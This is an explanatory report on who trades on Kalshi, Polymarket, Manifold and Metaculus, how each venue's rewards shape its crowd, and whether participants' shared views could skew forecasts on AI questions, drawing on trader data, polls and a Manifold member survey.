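# Who trades on prediction markets and forecasting sites, and whether their views skew the prices on AI questions

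## How the four venues reward forecasters and whom the reward attracts

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell claims on future events, such as who will win an election, whether a central bank will cut interest rates, or which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month. A claim pays out only if the event happens, so its price works as a rough probability, and newspapers now quote these prices much as they quote polls. Forecasting sites produce the same kind of number without trading, by combining the probabilities their members enter.

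Four venues host many of the public forecasts on AI. Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which grew up around cryptocurrency, both use real money. Manifold uses play money. Metaculus scores its members' forecasts and awards some prizes. Each venue has its own crowd, and none was chosen to represent the public or AI researchers, so a 30% chance on an AI milestone may reflect the kind of person who uses the site rather than the evidence. What each venue rewards strongly influences who takes part.

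### Event contracts and their prices

Prediction markets trade event contracts, which pay 1 dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. In Kalshi's example, a New York resident who expects rents to rise next month buys a hundred Yes contracts and receives 100 dollars when rents do rise. If each contract cost 40 cents, the resident gains 60 dollars, but would have lost 40 had rents stayed flat. Someone else has to take the opposite side by paying 60 cents for each No contract, and the two payments make up the dollar that goes to whoever is right.

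Now suppose the event has a 45% chance. A Yes contract is then worth 45 cents on average, so anyone who knows this gains on average by buying at 40 cents and has reason to keep buying until the price reaches 45. Someone who believes the chance is 35% has a similar reason to buy No. This trading makes the price track the probability, and Polymarket accordingly tells its users to read a 65-cent share as a 65% chance.

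Polymarket says "the market believes" in that chance. This shorthand is usually harmless, but it is misleading here because a market has no beliefs. Its price marks the point at which the people who traded, with the money they were willing to risk, saw no more trades worth making.

Some beliefs never affect the price. Polymarket normally displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest asking price. In its own example, the highest bid for Yes is 34 cents and the lowest asking price is 40, so the site shows 37. A visitor who puts the chance at 39% thinks the displayed price is too low, but doesn't trade because they would have to pay 40 cents for something they think is worth 39.

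### How the community prediction differs

Metaculus members forecast without buying anything. They move a slider to the probability they think is right and can revise it until the question closes. The site publishes a community prediction, which is the median of members' forecasts (the middle value when they are put in order), with more weight given to recent ones. In an example from Metaculus, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it drops to 50%, halfway between the two remaining forecasts.

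When the same three people trade in a market, the price depends on how much money each will risk. If Alex is rich and certain, and is ready to spend ten thousand dollars while Bailey and Cedar risk twenty each, the price will end up near 80 cents. On Metaculus, Alex has one forecast like everybody else, and could raise it to 99% without moving the median of the three.

People have argued for years over which is better. A trader quoted in *Metaculus and medians*, a forum discussion, found the site hard to take seriously because "you can't size your bets", so an expert who is sure that a claim is false counts no more than a stranger who is making things up. The case for the median, in the same discussion, is that giving each member one vote mostly shuts out cranks. That is true, but a median offers no protection when most members lean the same way. Metaculus concedes this in its FAQ, which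 says that individual biases cancel out provided that the whole group "is not biased in the same way".

A trader who thinks the price is right has nothing to gain by trading and stays away, but a Metaculus member who agrees with the crowd can still enter a forecast and earn a score for it. The community prediction therefore includes people who never disagreed with it, whom a market price leaves out.

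### What a good forecaster gains

Kalshi pays dollars, less a fee. In a 2022 filing with its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), Kalshi gave its general trading fee as

fee = 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P),

where C is the number of contracts and P the price in dollars, with the total rounded up to the next cent. The fee is largest for contracts near 50 cents and shrinks towards either end. On a contract at 40 cents it came to about 1.7 cents, which is a third of what a trader with a five-cent advantage expects to make.

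Polymarket pays 1 pUSD for each winning share. pUSD is a token that Polymarket backs with USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. On another service, Polymarket Exchange, accounts hold a balance in ordinary currency, according to Polymarket's *Collateral and Margin*. The contract is the same on both, so someone who buys a share at 40 cents can lose 40 cents or gain 60.

Manifold gives each new user 1,000 mana, a play currency that users can't turn into cash. A correct share pays one mana. Trading well is the main way to earn more, but users can also collect 5 to 25 mana a day for making at least one prediction every day, 100 for creating a market in a given week and 1,000 for bringing in a friend, or they can buy mana. A large balance may therefore reflect accurate forecasts, regular activity or many referrals. Manifold says its traders compete for social prestige and a sense of progression.

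Manifold did try cash. In 2024 it told users in *Why pivot* that the site was not working as a business and that real money could bring prediction markets to "a much larger audience". It then ran "sweepstakes" markets from which winners could withdraw dollars. By March 2025 these had closed, and Manifold told its investors that the legal and competitive landscape had changed. Sweepstakes had been a tested way around federal restrictions on election and sports markets, it said, and those restrictions were falling away. The site has run on play money since.

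Metaculus rewards forecasters mostly with scores. The Baseline score compares a forecast with an impartial starting point, and the Peer score compares it with everyone else's forecasts. In the case above, if the event happens, Alex gets a Peer score of +96 and Cedar gets −106. The Baseline accuracy leaderboard adds up scores across questions, so a member's total rises with the number of accurate predictions they share, as Metaculus said when it introduced the system in 2023. This favours people with broad curiosity and a lot of time over someone who knows one subject very well and forecasts on only a few questions a year.

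Metaculus also offers some prize money. The Metaculus Cup, held three times a year, has a prize pool of 5,000 dollars. In a policy contest held with RAND, the American research institute, the most accurate forecaster won 927 dollars, and the biggest single prize, 1,600 dollars, went to a university student for written comments. The *Bridgewater Contest*, held with the investment firm Bridgewater in early 2026, had a pool of 30,000 dollars and offered a possible route to a job, since several top forecasters had received offers after the previous round. Nobody loses money by entering these contests. *Less Noise, More Truth*, by Metaculus staff, ranks the desire to be right, to learn and to contribute to a public resource above the prizes as motives, which is easy to believe given the size of the prizes.

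### How the reward selects people

How much money a forecaster can make strongly affects who takes an interest. Suppose a trader correctly believes that an event has a 45% chance, and other people are offering $2,000 worth of shares at 40 cents each. The trader can buy 5,000 shares, which will pay $2,250 on average, for an expected gain of $250. If $200,000 worth of shares are on offer, the expected gain is $25,000, while in a play-money market the trader gains no real money.

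If it takes ten hours of reading to be confident that the chance is 45% and not 40%, the 250 dollars works out to 25 dollars an hour, or under 17 after the fee in Kalshi's 2022 formula. That is an average, and in 55 cases out of 100 the trader loses the whole 2,000 dollars. Hardly anyone would do the reading for that. The people who take the bet are those who have already done the reading because they follow the subject for work or pleasure, and those who never meant to do any and enjoy having money at stake.

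An expected profit of 25,000 dollars is enough to pay a professional. A trading firm can hire an analyst for several weeks, and it can place many such bets so that the likely loss on any one of them (200,000 dollars, with the same 55% chance) does not ruin it. The firm doesn't need any interest in AI, and it might start with no knowledge of the subject and learn a great deal in two months.

With play money, forecasters' remaining motives are interest in the question, enjoyment of the game and reputation. The reward on Metaculus is about as small. Someone who enters 45% when everyone else is at 40% gains on average roughly half a point of Peer score if 45% is the correct probability. So people use these two sites because they like forecasting or care about the topic, and people who care about a topic tend to have opinions on it.

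Unpaid crowds do not necessarily forecast worse. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) rejects the claim that markets need real money, citing an experiment he ran more than twenty years ago, though he has also made his living from such markets for 25 years. More money does not reliably bring better forecasts either. An essay in Asterisk (2026) by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus examined several thousand Kalshi and Polymarket questions of potential public use. It found that heavier trading went with greater accuracy on markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, but found no significant relation on shorter ones. One possible explanation the essay offers is that people bet the most money on entertaining subjects, where traders are less informed.

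Prices in markets with very little money seem to be inaccurate, though the evidence is thin. When Kalshi opened in 2021, it offered weekly questions on COVID-19 that drew about $8,000 each. One of them, on whether German cases would pass a certain level in late December, traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit and later resolved Yes.

The return on a trade also depends on how long the question takes to settle. A trader who pays 40 cents for a contract worth 45 can expect a return of 12.5%, which is excellent if the question settles next month but only about 2.4% a year if it settles in five years. Hanania's *Prediction Markets Need Prestige Signals to Fulfill Their Mission* discusses a 2024 essay by Nick Whitaker and J Zachary Mazlish, who pointed out that one trader's gain on a prediction market is another's loss, so traders as a group lose money after fees. Company shares, by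 contrast, tend to grow in value, so ordinary savers have no reason to use prediction markets. That leaves people who think they know better than the price and people who like to bet, and the first group does best where there are many of the second. A distant question about AI attracts few casual bettors and ties up money for years, so people trading for profit will mostly look elsewhere.

Barriers to entry also affect who takes part. Polymarket users normally hold funds in a crypto wallet, though signing up through an emailed link and wallets that handle the technicalities have made this easier. SailGP's *How Kalshi Works*, a promotional guide, says users verify their accounts before depositing money. Real-money venues are also subject to gambling and financial laws, which differ by country and, in the United States, by state. Signing up for Manifold requires a Google or Apple login and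 takes under a minute. The Metaculus competition rules allow anyone aged 13 or over to enter from almost anywhere in the world, although winners must prove their identity and file tax forms to collect cash, and residents of countries under American sanctions can win only medals and rankings.

The venues also differ in what they offer to bet on. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets by the blogger Scott Alexander, put sports at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume in January 2026 and 37% of Polymarket's. Over a longer period, Asterisk puts sports at about 90% of Kalshi's volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together at more than 80% of Polymarket's. Alexander attributes the difference to regulation: American officials tolerate sports bets but dislike contracts on wars, and Polymarket long operated offshore. AI markets are tiny by comparison. Asterisk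 counted dozens of them, with a combined volume of 25 million dollars, mainly on which company would have the top model on a given date. Many of the traders on an AI question at Kalshi or Polymarket may have come to the site for sports. On Manifold anyone can write a question, so the topics follow users' interests. Metaculus lists AI among its main subjects, along with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people worry about AI.

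Advertising can work against accuracy. *Polymarket Says Its Markets Reveal The Truth* (Masnick, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that influencers hired by Polymarket faked winning bets in their videos. One student appeared to have won $100,000. If the report is right, the company was recruiting people who hoped for a quick win. Such people bring little information themselves, though better-informed traders can profit from them.

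The last influence is the community in which a venue began, and for AI it may be the most important. The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce the dangers of technologies such as AI. Manifold got early money from a grant programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blog is a gathering place for rationalists, a community that also meets on the forum LessWrong and takes a strong interest in forecasting and AI risk. The ties are still close. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* offered 10,000 dollars in prizes on Metaculus for forecasts on questions that the blog's readers had suggested. People who hear about a forecasting site from a blog that often discusses AI risk will probably arrive with views on AI risk.

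### Who takes part, whose beliefs count, and whether the number is skewed

None of this shows that any price or forecast is wrong. Complaints that prediction markets are "biased" tend to conflate who takes part, whose beliefs count in the price, and whether the price errs in a particular direction. These can vary independently.

Suppose 950 enthusiasts who expect rapid AI progress and 50 professionals without strong feelings about AI trade on whether some AI system will pass a difficult test by the end of the year. If each enthusiast stakes 20 dollars and each professional stakes 5,000, the enthusiasts make up 95% of the traders but only 7% of the money. A survey of the traders would suggest a lopsided market, but the price would mostly follow the professionals. Participation and influence also differ on Metaculus. The site runs a tournament for forecasting bots three times a year and offers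 50,000 dollars in prizes each season, ten times the pool of the Metaculus Cup, but its community prediction excludes bots by default.

Knowing whose beliefs count does not settle whether the number is right. In the imaginary market, the 950 enthusiasts may have been correct about AI, in which case the professionals' money pulled the price away from the truth. A thousand people drawn at random from the whole population would have no selection gap, meaning they would not differ from the population on any trait that matters, but they could still be badly wrong about AI if most people underrate how fast it moves. Finding out whether a venue's numbers are skewed requires comparing many of them with what happened.

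"Ideological skew" here means an error in a venue's numbers that runs consistently in one direction and comes from an outlook its participants share. The outlook may be political, as when traders who favour one party overprice its candidates. It may also be about AI, such as a belief that progress will be fast or slow, or that the technology is dangerous or the danger is hype. The two need separate treatment because a venue could split evenly between left and right and still consist almost entirely of people who expect AGI within ten years. The definition excludes errors with other causes, such as fees or thin trading. It also excludes cases where participants share strong views but the numbers are accurate. If a site full of people who expect AGI soon gives AI milestones a 60% chance, and about 60% of them happen on time, it has a selection gap but no ideological skew.

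## Who trades on Polymarket and Kalshi, counted by people and by money

The typical user of a real-money prediction market is a young man. Of Kalshi's 4 million active users in 2026, about 3 million are male and six in ten are aged 18 to 34, according to CBS News' *Prediction markets offer the lure of fast money*. One user, a 29-year-old engineer in Oklahoma City, bets mostly on basketball and hoped to win enough to help relatives who were short of money. His balance once reached almost $4,600 but later fell to $1,700, $800 less than he had put in.

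Casual users like him make up most of the traders, but a few hundred very active accounts can trade more money than all of them combined.

### What polls of Americans found

Polls show the same pattern by age and sex as Kalshi's head count. Harty and Cousens surveyed 1,000 registered voters for the polling organisation Navigator Research and reported the results in *Americans Oppose Unfair Prediction Markets Usage, Even if Few Are Following It* (2026). Among men aged 18 to 34, 39% said they sometimes or frequently bet on prediction markets, compared with 23% of women of the same age, 2% of baby boomers and 14% of all voters.

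Polls disagree widely about how many people use prediction markets. In Verasight's *What Americans think about prediction markets* (2026), 80% of adults said they never bet on them, which leaves a fifth who do or have done. The crypto investment firm Paradigm (2026) found that 46% of men and 31% of women said they had used them. In the American Institute for Boys and Men's *Most Americans see prediction markets as more like gambling than investing* (2026), only 96 of the 2,363 people polled by Ipsos (4%) had used one in the previous six months, even though Ipsos deliberately included extra young men.

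Some of this gap comes from the wording, since "ever" covers more people than "in the last six months", but the lower figures also look more believable. The same Ipsos poll found that only 26% of men aged 18 to 24 had used any betting service in the last six months, including sportsbooks and fantasy sports, which is hard to reconcile with Navigator's 39% for prediction markets alone. Navigator recruited from an online panel that people sign up for, and such people may well spend more time on betting apps than others do. Its 14% would also come to more than 20 million registered voters, five times Kalshi's number of active users.

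In the Ipsos poll, half of the users said they used the sites mainly for entertainment and 41% said they wanted to make money. With 96 respondents, the margin of error is around ten points either way, so the poll can't show which motive is more common, but it does suggest that both are widespread.

Prediction market users engaged with cryptocurrency at three times the national rate, and 40 to 50% of them also bet on sports, according to Parameter's (2026) summary of results from Ian Baer, who produces a study of consumer behaviour called the ELI Report. Baer told an interviewer that he had expected to find crypto enthusiasts and sports gamblers, as is commonly believed, but the share who bet on sports was lower than people in the industry had assumed. About 90% of users were men. Blockport's *ELI* adds that many are software developers and other tech workers, concentrated in cities such as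 Austin and Nashville.

If that is right, it matters for AI questions because professional software developers are more likely than most people to follow AI closely. But Baer used AI to look for patterns in data on people's shopping, media habits and social media. This method probably detects enthusiasts who discuss prediction markets online more easily than it detects people who bet on basketball on Kalshi twice a month.

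### Kalshi's 2024 election traders

Much better data exist for Kalshi's 2024 election contracts. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) describes who traded them and how much, using anonymised records that Kalshi gave the two researchers. The records run from 4 October 2024, when Kalshi began listing election contracts, to the election on 5 November. Kalshi benefits from research that shows its markets in a good light, which is a reason for caution. The sex of each trader is also an estimate, which is missing for 20% of users.

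Men made up 85.8% of the traders and 96.9% of the dollar volume. Just over half of the traders (51.5%) were under 30, compared with 19.6% of American citizens of voting age. Only 7.9% were 50 or older. Traders under 30 accounted for a smaller share of volume, 42.1%. People aged 30 to 34 made up 15.5% of traders but 23.6% of volume, the largest increase of any age group.

The differences are larger when traders are grouped by how often they traded, as in this table. Each group's return is its total profit after fees divided by the total dollars it traded.

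| Trades per person | Share of traders | Share of volume | Share of purchases | Men | Under 30 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 1% | 79.4% | 47.5% | −55.9% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 13% | 85.3% | 53.2% | −9.6% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 22% | 89.2% | 51.4% | −9.5% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | 24% | 92.1% | 43.8% | −1.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | 39% | 95.5% | 32.9% | +1.5% |

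Seven in ten traders made ten trades or fewer, and together they produced 2% of the volume. The 0.2% who made more than 5,000 trades produced 78.7%. Crane and Strumpf's main tables cover about 193,000 people, so 0.2% is roughly 400 accounts. Men hold nearly all of these accounts, and people over 30 hold two-thirds.

The column for purchases, calculated from the same paper, shows a less lopsided split. Crane and Strumpf report that traders spent about $314 million buying contracts that favoured one party or the other. The heaviest traders spent $122 million of that (39%), while people with 100 trades or fewer spent 37%. Volume counts sales as well as purchases, which raises the share of anyone who buys and sells all day, but reselling alone doesn't seem enough to explain why the heaviest traders make up 39% of purchases and 78.7% of volume. On either measure, a few hundred accounts have a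 larger share than all the casual traders combined, but the claim that casual traders hardly matter depends on using volume.

These few hundred accounts are unlikely to belong to people with strong feelings about the election. Five thousand trades in 33 days is about 150 a day, which Crane and Strumpf take to mean that the trader either watched the market continuously or used an algorithm. Traders who held sizeable positions on both sides of the presidential contracts accounted for 92% of the group's volume. Holding both sides makes more sense for someone profiting from the gap between buying and selling prices than for someone with an opinion about who will win. Such a trader might offer to buy at 34 cents and sell at 40, keeping the six-cent difference whenever both offers are filled.

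The last column gives returns as a share of all the dollars traded. Active traders use the same money again and again, so a 1.5% return can be a large gain on what they deposited. Someone who deposits $10,000 and turns it over fifty times has traded $500,000, and 1.5% of that is $7,500, or 75% of the deposit. The returns also depend heavily on the 2024 presidential election. Most of the one-trade users' money was on Kamala Harris and most of the heaviest traders' money was on Donald Trump, so the column would look different if Harris had won.

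The average Kalshi trader lived in an area that voted 44.8% Republican in 2024, a modest 4.5 points below the 49.3% for the average American resident. Weighted by money, the figure falls to 27.7%, because 1% of zip codes produced 76.7% of the volume and most heavy trading came from Democratic cities. Since so few accounts produced most of the volume, the money-weighted figure may reflect where a few hundred professionals live more than where Kalshi's customers live in general.

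Kalshi's customers have probably changed since then. Politics made up 90% of its trading in October and November 2024, before the company introduced sports, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*. Sports now dominate its trading. The smaller male share in the 2026 head count (about 75%, against 86%) hints that the millions who have joined to bet on basketball may differ from the 2024 traders. Nobody seems to have published an equally detailed breakdown of Kalshi's traders since sports were introduced.

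### Polymarket's anonymous wallets

Polymarket's trades are public, so anyone can see what each account bought and at what price, but the accounts are crypto wallets that don't show their owners' age, sex or home address. Crane and Strumpf say they have no data on Polymarket's traders comparable with Kalshi's.

Most of Polymarket's money seems to come from outside the United States. Its main international service is officially closed to Americans, though they can get in with a VPN, software that hides a user's location. Crane and Strumpf cite an estimate by Crane that Americans produced about 30% of that service's volume in the year to April 2026, with a range from 19% to 48%. Polymarket also runs a newer service for Americans, which the CFTC regulates. It handled $1.3 billion of trading in April 2026, compared with $9 billion on the international service. The American polls described above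 are therefore a reasonable guide to Kalshi's traders but a poor one to Polymarket's.

Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* covers 16,836 accounts, found by collecting the 4,000 most recent trades on each of ten busy events on different topics in early May 2026. Of these accounts, 11,989 were active between 7 May and 19 June. The median account made 46 trades on 10 separate days. The average trade was worth $6.50, and the typical trader spent a little over $600 in the six weeks and lost less than $2.

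| Trades in six weeks | Share of accounts | Gain or loss | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 24% | Lost more than $1,000 | 9% |
| 10 to 99 | 39% | Lost $100 to $1,000 | 15% |
| 100 to 999 | 27% | Gained or lost less than $100 | 58% |
| 1,000 or more | 11% | Made $100 to $1,000 | 11% |
| | | Made more than $1,000 | 7% |

The median trader placed about three-quarters of their trades on a single topic, and 24% traded on only one topic. Among the accounts that specialised, the median number of trades was 69 for those focused on sports, 59 for crypto and 13 for politics.

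Pew's sample probably overstates how often the typical user trades. An account that trades a thousand times a month is far more likely to appear among the latest 4,000 trades than one that trades twice. Pew also started from ten popular events, so its sample would miss nearly everyone who visits Polymarket only for a niche subject such as AI.

In Pew's data, the typical account with at least 1,000 trades lost about $140. Of these accounts, 33% lost more than $1,000 and 27% made that much. Kalshi's heaviest traders made money overall, but that result pools everyone's profits, while Pew looked at accounts one by one. A group can make money overall when most of its members lose, and only about 30% of the people with more than 100 trades on Kalshi finished with a profit. A small number of people evidently collect most of the gains.

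Trading on Polymarket is highly concentrated. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), which covers 1.14 billion transaction records, found that the top 1% of more than 3.1 million wallets accounted for 79.2% of trading by value. Profits are even more concentrated. CBS News cites a Wall Street Journal analysis in which 0.1% of accounts took more than 67% of the profits, and an estimate by the financial firm Citizens that the median prediction market user loses 8%.

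All these figures count wallets, not people. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one. In 2024 a single trader used several accounts to build a bet on Trump reported at more than $30 million. A wallet count would have shown that trader as several large traders, so trading could be more concentrated than the wallet figures suggest. Shared wallets would make trading look more concentrated than it is, and there is no good estimate of how common either practice is.

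### Who trades the AI contracts

There seems to be no published study of who trades AI contracts on Polymarket or Kalshi. Outsiders could not easily do one for Kalshi because its public trade records carry no user identifier, as *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) notes. For Polymarket, a researcher could list every wallet that has traded on an AI question and look up what else it bought, how often it traded and whether it made money. That would at least show whether AI traders are AI specialists or sports bettors who occasionally trade AI contracts.

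AI contracts are too small a share of trading to show up in most statistics. Pew's figures put sports, politics and cryptocurrency at 91% of Kalshi's volume and 90% of Polymarket's since July 2024. The remaining tenth includes AI, the weather, the words public figures will use in speeches and much else. *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) put trading on AI contracts across all sites at about $20 million in August 2025. Kalshi and Polymarket together handled just under $5 billion the following month, so AI was perhaps 0.4% of the total. Kalshi's AI volume had grown tenfold since January, according to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025), but the largest contract it mentions, on which company would have the best AI at the end of the year, had $8.1 million in trading.

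Individual contracts have since grown. The January 2026 question on which company would have the best AI model reached $29.0 million, according to the listing on Accrue. This is more than Asterisk's total of $25 million for dozens of AI markets, so the two figures must measure different things. About $7.5 million of the volume was on whether the winner would be Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, which did not win. Much of that trading probably did not reflect people's views of Meituan's language models.

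How venues measure volume may be part of the answer. Pew's figures count each contract at the full dollar it might pay, whatever the buyer spent. If the listing does the same, someone who spends $1 on a thousand Meituan shares at a tenth of a cent each adds $1,000 to the volume. Other traders buy No on hopeless outcomes at 99 cents or more for a small, nearly certain gain. Neither kind of trade is much evidence of what people think of AI, so less money backs opinions on AI than the volume suggests, though it is impossible to tell how much less.

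The January question asked which company would top the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where users compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. If two companies tied, the contract would go to the one whose name came first in the alphabet. Such rules still differ between sites. For December 2026, according to DeFi Rate, Polymarket's contract names a company and settles at noon Eastern time, while Kalshi's names a specific model and settles at 10 a.m., so a late change on the leaderboard could make the same forecast right on one site and wrong on the other. Traders do well on these contracts by watching the leaderboard, reading the rules closely and noticing when a new model is about to appear, none of which requires a view on how fast AI will progress over the next ten years.

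Raab describes the hobbyists who do this as searching social media and ranking sites for clues. One of them, Foster McCoy, once made $10,000. They sound rather like the software people in the ELI Report, but a newspaper portrait of one successful trader isn't a representative sample. Large traders on Polymarket do tend to specialise. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* found that only three of the 100 wallets with the most money traded were also among the 100 that had traded on the most events. So some of the money on AI may well come from people who trade on little else. It's equally possible that big traders from other subjects dominate AI contracts, because a few thousand dollars is a lot in a small market.

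Software does part of the trading. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) tracked Polymarket wallets identified as likely skilled traders. Between 6 and 13 October 2026, 971 of them made 3,380,953 purchases and sales, an average of about 3,500 each, or one every three or four minutes, day and night. A few very active wallets may have raised the average, but nobody trades at that pace by hand for a week. AI models have started trading too. In the benchmark *Prediction Arena* (2026), they have accounts on Polymarket and Kalshi, place their own trades and keep notes, and on Polymarket they search the whole site for bets that look profitable. Some venues have also set up their own trading arms, which regulators are examining, as Yang reports in *Why Regulators Are Scrutinizing Prediction Markets' Trading Arms*. It is unknown how much of the trading volume on AI questions comes from programs, or how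 much of that comes from programs with any information about AI.

The last group is people who work at AI companies. They have an advantage that outsiders can't get from public information, since many of these contracts depend on things their employers have already decided, such as the date of a product launch. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reported that OpenAI changed its rules to forbid staff from betting with confidential information and then fired an employee for doing so. Semafor contacted more than 100 companies and firms and found that few had explicit rules on the subject.

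There may have been other insider trades. Unusual Whales, a firm that looks for suspicious trades, pointed to bets on the launch of OpenAI's web browser. In the 40 hours before the launch, 13 new wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. That is about $24,000 per wallet, a lot for a hobbyist's first bet. But the wallets could belong to 13 employees, to one employee, or to outsiders who had heard a rumour. The firm's chief executive says that such trading is "happening all over the place", but he has a commercial interest in saying so.

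The best-known insider case involving a company that builds AI concerned bets on popular searches, not on AI. In May 2026 American prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with making more than $1.2 million on Polymarket from confidential data (Associated Press, *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million*, 2026). The contracts were on who would top Google's "Year in Search" rankings for 2025. Prosecutors say he first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar, then switched to the singer D4vd when internal figures showed searches moving that way. According to the complaint, the tool he used was marked "Google Confidential" in red at the top (Fortune, 2026). These are allegations, and in September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

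Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets had courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets add a useful signal. Polymarket has since rewritten its rules to forbid trading on contracts where the user may have confidential information or could influence the outcome. An insider who breaks this rule pushes the price towards the truth and takes money from whoever is on the other side of the trade, but only on questions that somebody already knows the answer to. An OpenAI engineer may know which week the next model will come out, but has only an informed opinion on whether AI will match people at most mental work by 2035.

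## Who forecasts on Manifold and Metaculus

No records like Kalshi's election records exist for Manifold or Metaculus, and neither site seems to have published a breakdown of its members by age, sex, job or politics. The best evidence about their members is where each site found them, plus a survey that one Manifold user ran. Manifold also offered cash for about six months, which probably attracted a different sort of person.

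### Where Manifold found its users

Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021, according to *Manifold (prediction market)*, a copy of the site's Wikipedia entry. After an early grant from Astral Codex Ten, Manifold received $1.5 million from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed, and more than $340,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both funds supported causes that effective altruists care about, including work on the dangers of AI.

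Manifold looked for users in the same circles as its donors. Scott Alexander told his blog's readers when the site opened. *Manifold Markets*, an automatically generated index of the blog, lists 35 posts from February 2022 to March 2026 that mention the site. Manifold also announced its launch on the Effective Altruism Forum. The announcement described the site as "polished enough for general public usage", but on that forum it reached effective altruists rather than the general public.

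In a discussion on Manifold, one user asked why at least half of the trending questions seemed to be about AI and guessed that a famous AI figure had brought his followers to the site. The same user thought this would explain the site's many questions about Destiny, a political streamer. Another replied that "a lot of the initial users came from LessWrong". The founder of LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and he was an active Manifold user. These comments are recollections rather than counts of users, but they fit what the company did at its launch.

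Manifold's early rewards also suited effective altruists. Users could once donate their winnings to charity, at a rate of 100 mana to the dollar. Manifold took the idea from donor lotteries, in which people pool their donations and the winner decides where all the money goes. *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, a post from 2024, lists charities popular with effective altruists, including the Against Malaria Foundation, the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Long-Term Future Fund. A donation to shrimp welfare appeals more to someone who has thought hard about where to donate than to most people who bet on basketball.

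The company's conference, Manifest, brought the same people together. Guests at the first one, in Berkeley in 2023, included Yudkowsky, the AI safety video-maker Robert Miles, the election forecaster Nate Silver, Destiny, and Robin Hanson, an economist who helped develop the theory of prediction markets.

In 2025 Manifold told its investors that "a significant fraction" of its active users came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the investment firm Bridgewater and the trading firm Jane Street. It gave no numbers, and it had a reason to flatter its users, since it planned to make money by helping such firms recruit them. But the claim is believable. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), Alexander wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably hired forecasters to predict features of their models more because of the number of rationalists working there than because of wider commercial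 demand. If both are right, some people forecasting AI progress on Manifold help build the systems they are forecasting. They know more than outsiders, and they have also chosen to work in an industry that expects AI to matter a great deal.

Some Manifold forecasters also trade on real-money sites. Marcus Abramovich, whom Alexander quotes, called himself the number one forecaster on Manifold and said he had also made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket. He doubted the value of forecasting and compared it to the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, as a game effective altruists like to play. Given this overlap, an AI contract on Polymarket may have some of the same traders as the Manifold version, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

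### A survey of about 150 Manifold members

Plasma Bloggin, a Manifold user and blogger, surveyed fellow members and published the results in several parts. *Survey Results Pt. 4* covers philosophy and opens with a few findings from the earlier parts. Democrats outnumbered Republicans by even more than Plasma Bloggin had expected. The respondents were not "just a bunch of white guys", but the gender balance was more lopsided than in an earlier survey by another user, Pat. The post gives the direction of both imbalances but not their size, so its gender split can't be compared with the 86% of Kalshi's election traders who were men.

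The figures on religion are clearer. Asked what happens after death, 108 of 152 people (71%) chose "nothing". Eight expected heaven or hell, while nine expected a superintelligence or some other advanced technology to resurrect them. Few other groups are likely to expect technological resurrection as often as heaven or hell. Plasma Bloggin attributed this to the rationalist movement.

The survey also included Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that rationalists often discuss. A machine that has never been wrong predicts whether a player will take only a sealed box or also take an open box holding $1,000. It puts $1 million in the sealed box if it predicts that the player will take only that one, and otherwise leaves it empty. The player then chooses.

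The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so the second box always adds $1,000. The argument for taking one is that people who do so walk away with a million. Philosophers lean slightly towards two boxes, according to Plasma Bloggin, while LessWrong's users mostly favour one. Manifold's members sided with LessWrong: 129 chose one box, 13 chose both and 11 were undecided. That makes about 91% one-boxers among those who decided. (Plasma Bloggin writes that 92% were "two-boxers", which is evidently a slip.)

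This is weaker evidence of rationalist influence than it looks. Many people who have never heard of LessWrong might take one box when told that the machine has never been wrong, and the survey compares members only with philosophers, who are themselves unusual. Two other answers are stronger evidence.

In one survey, 43 of 159 people (27%) said the question of whether humans have free will is meaningless or has no true answer, compared with about 3.5% of philosophers. Rationalists commonly argue that disputes like this are really about the meaning of words.

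The other answer was to a free-response question about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of aliens. About a dozen of the roughly 115 answers mentioned "grabby aliens", Hanson's theory that expanding civilisations prevent new ones from arising in the space they occupy, so a young civilisation such as ours should expect to see none. People can pick one box out of common sense, but they would only use the phrase "grabby aliens" if they had read Hanson or people who read him.

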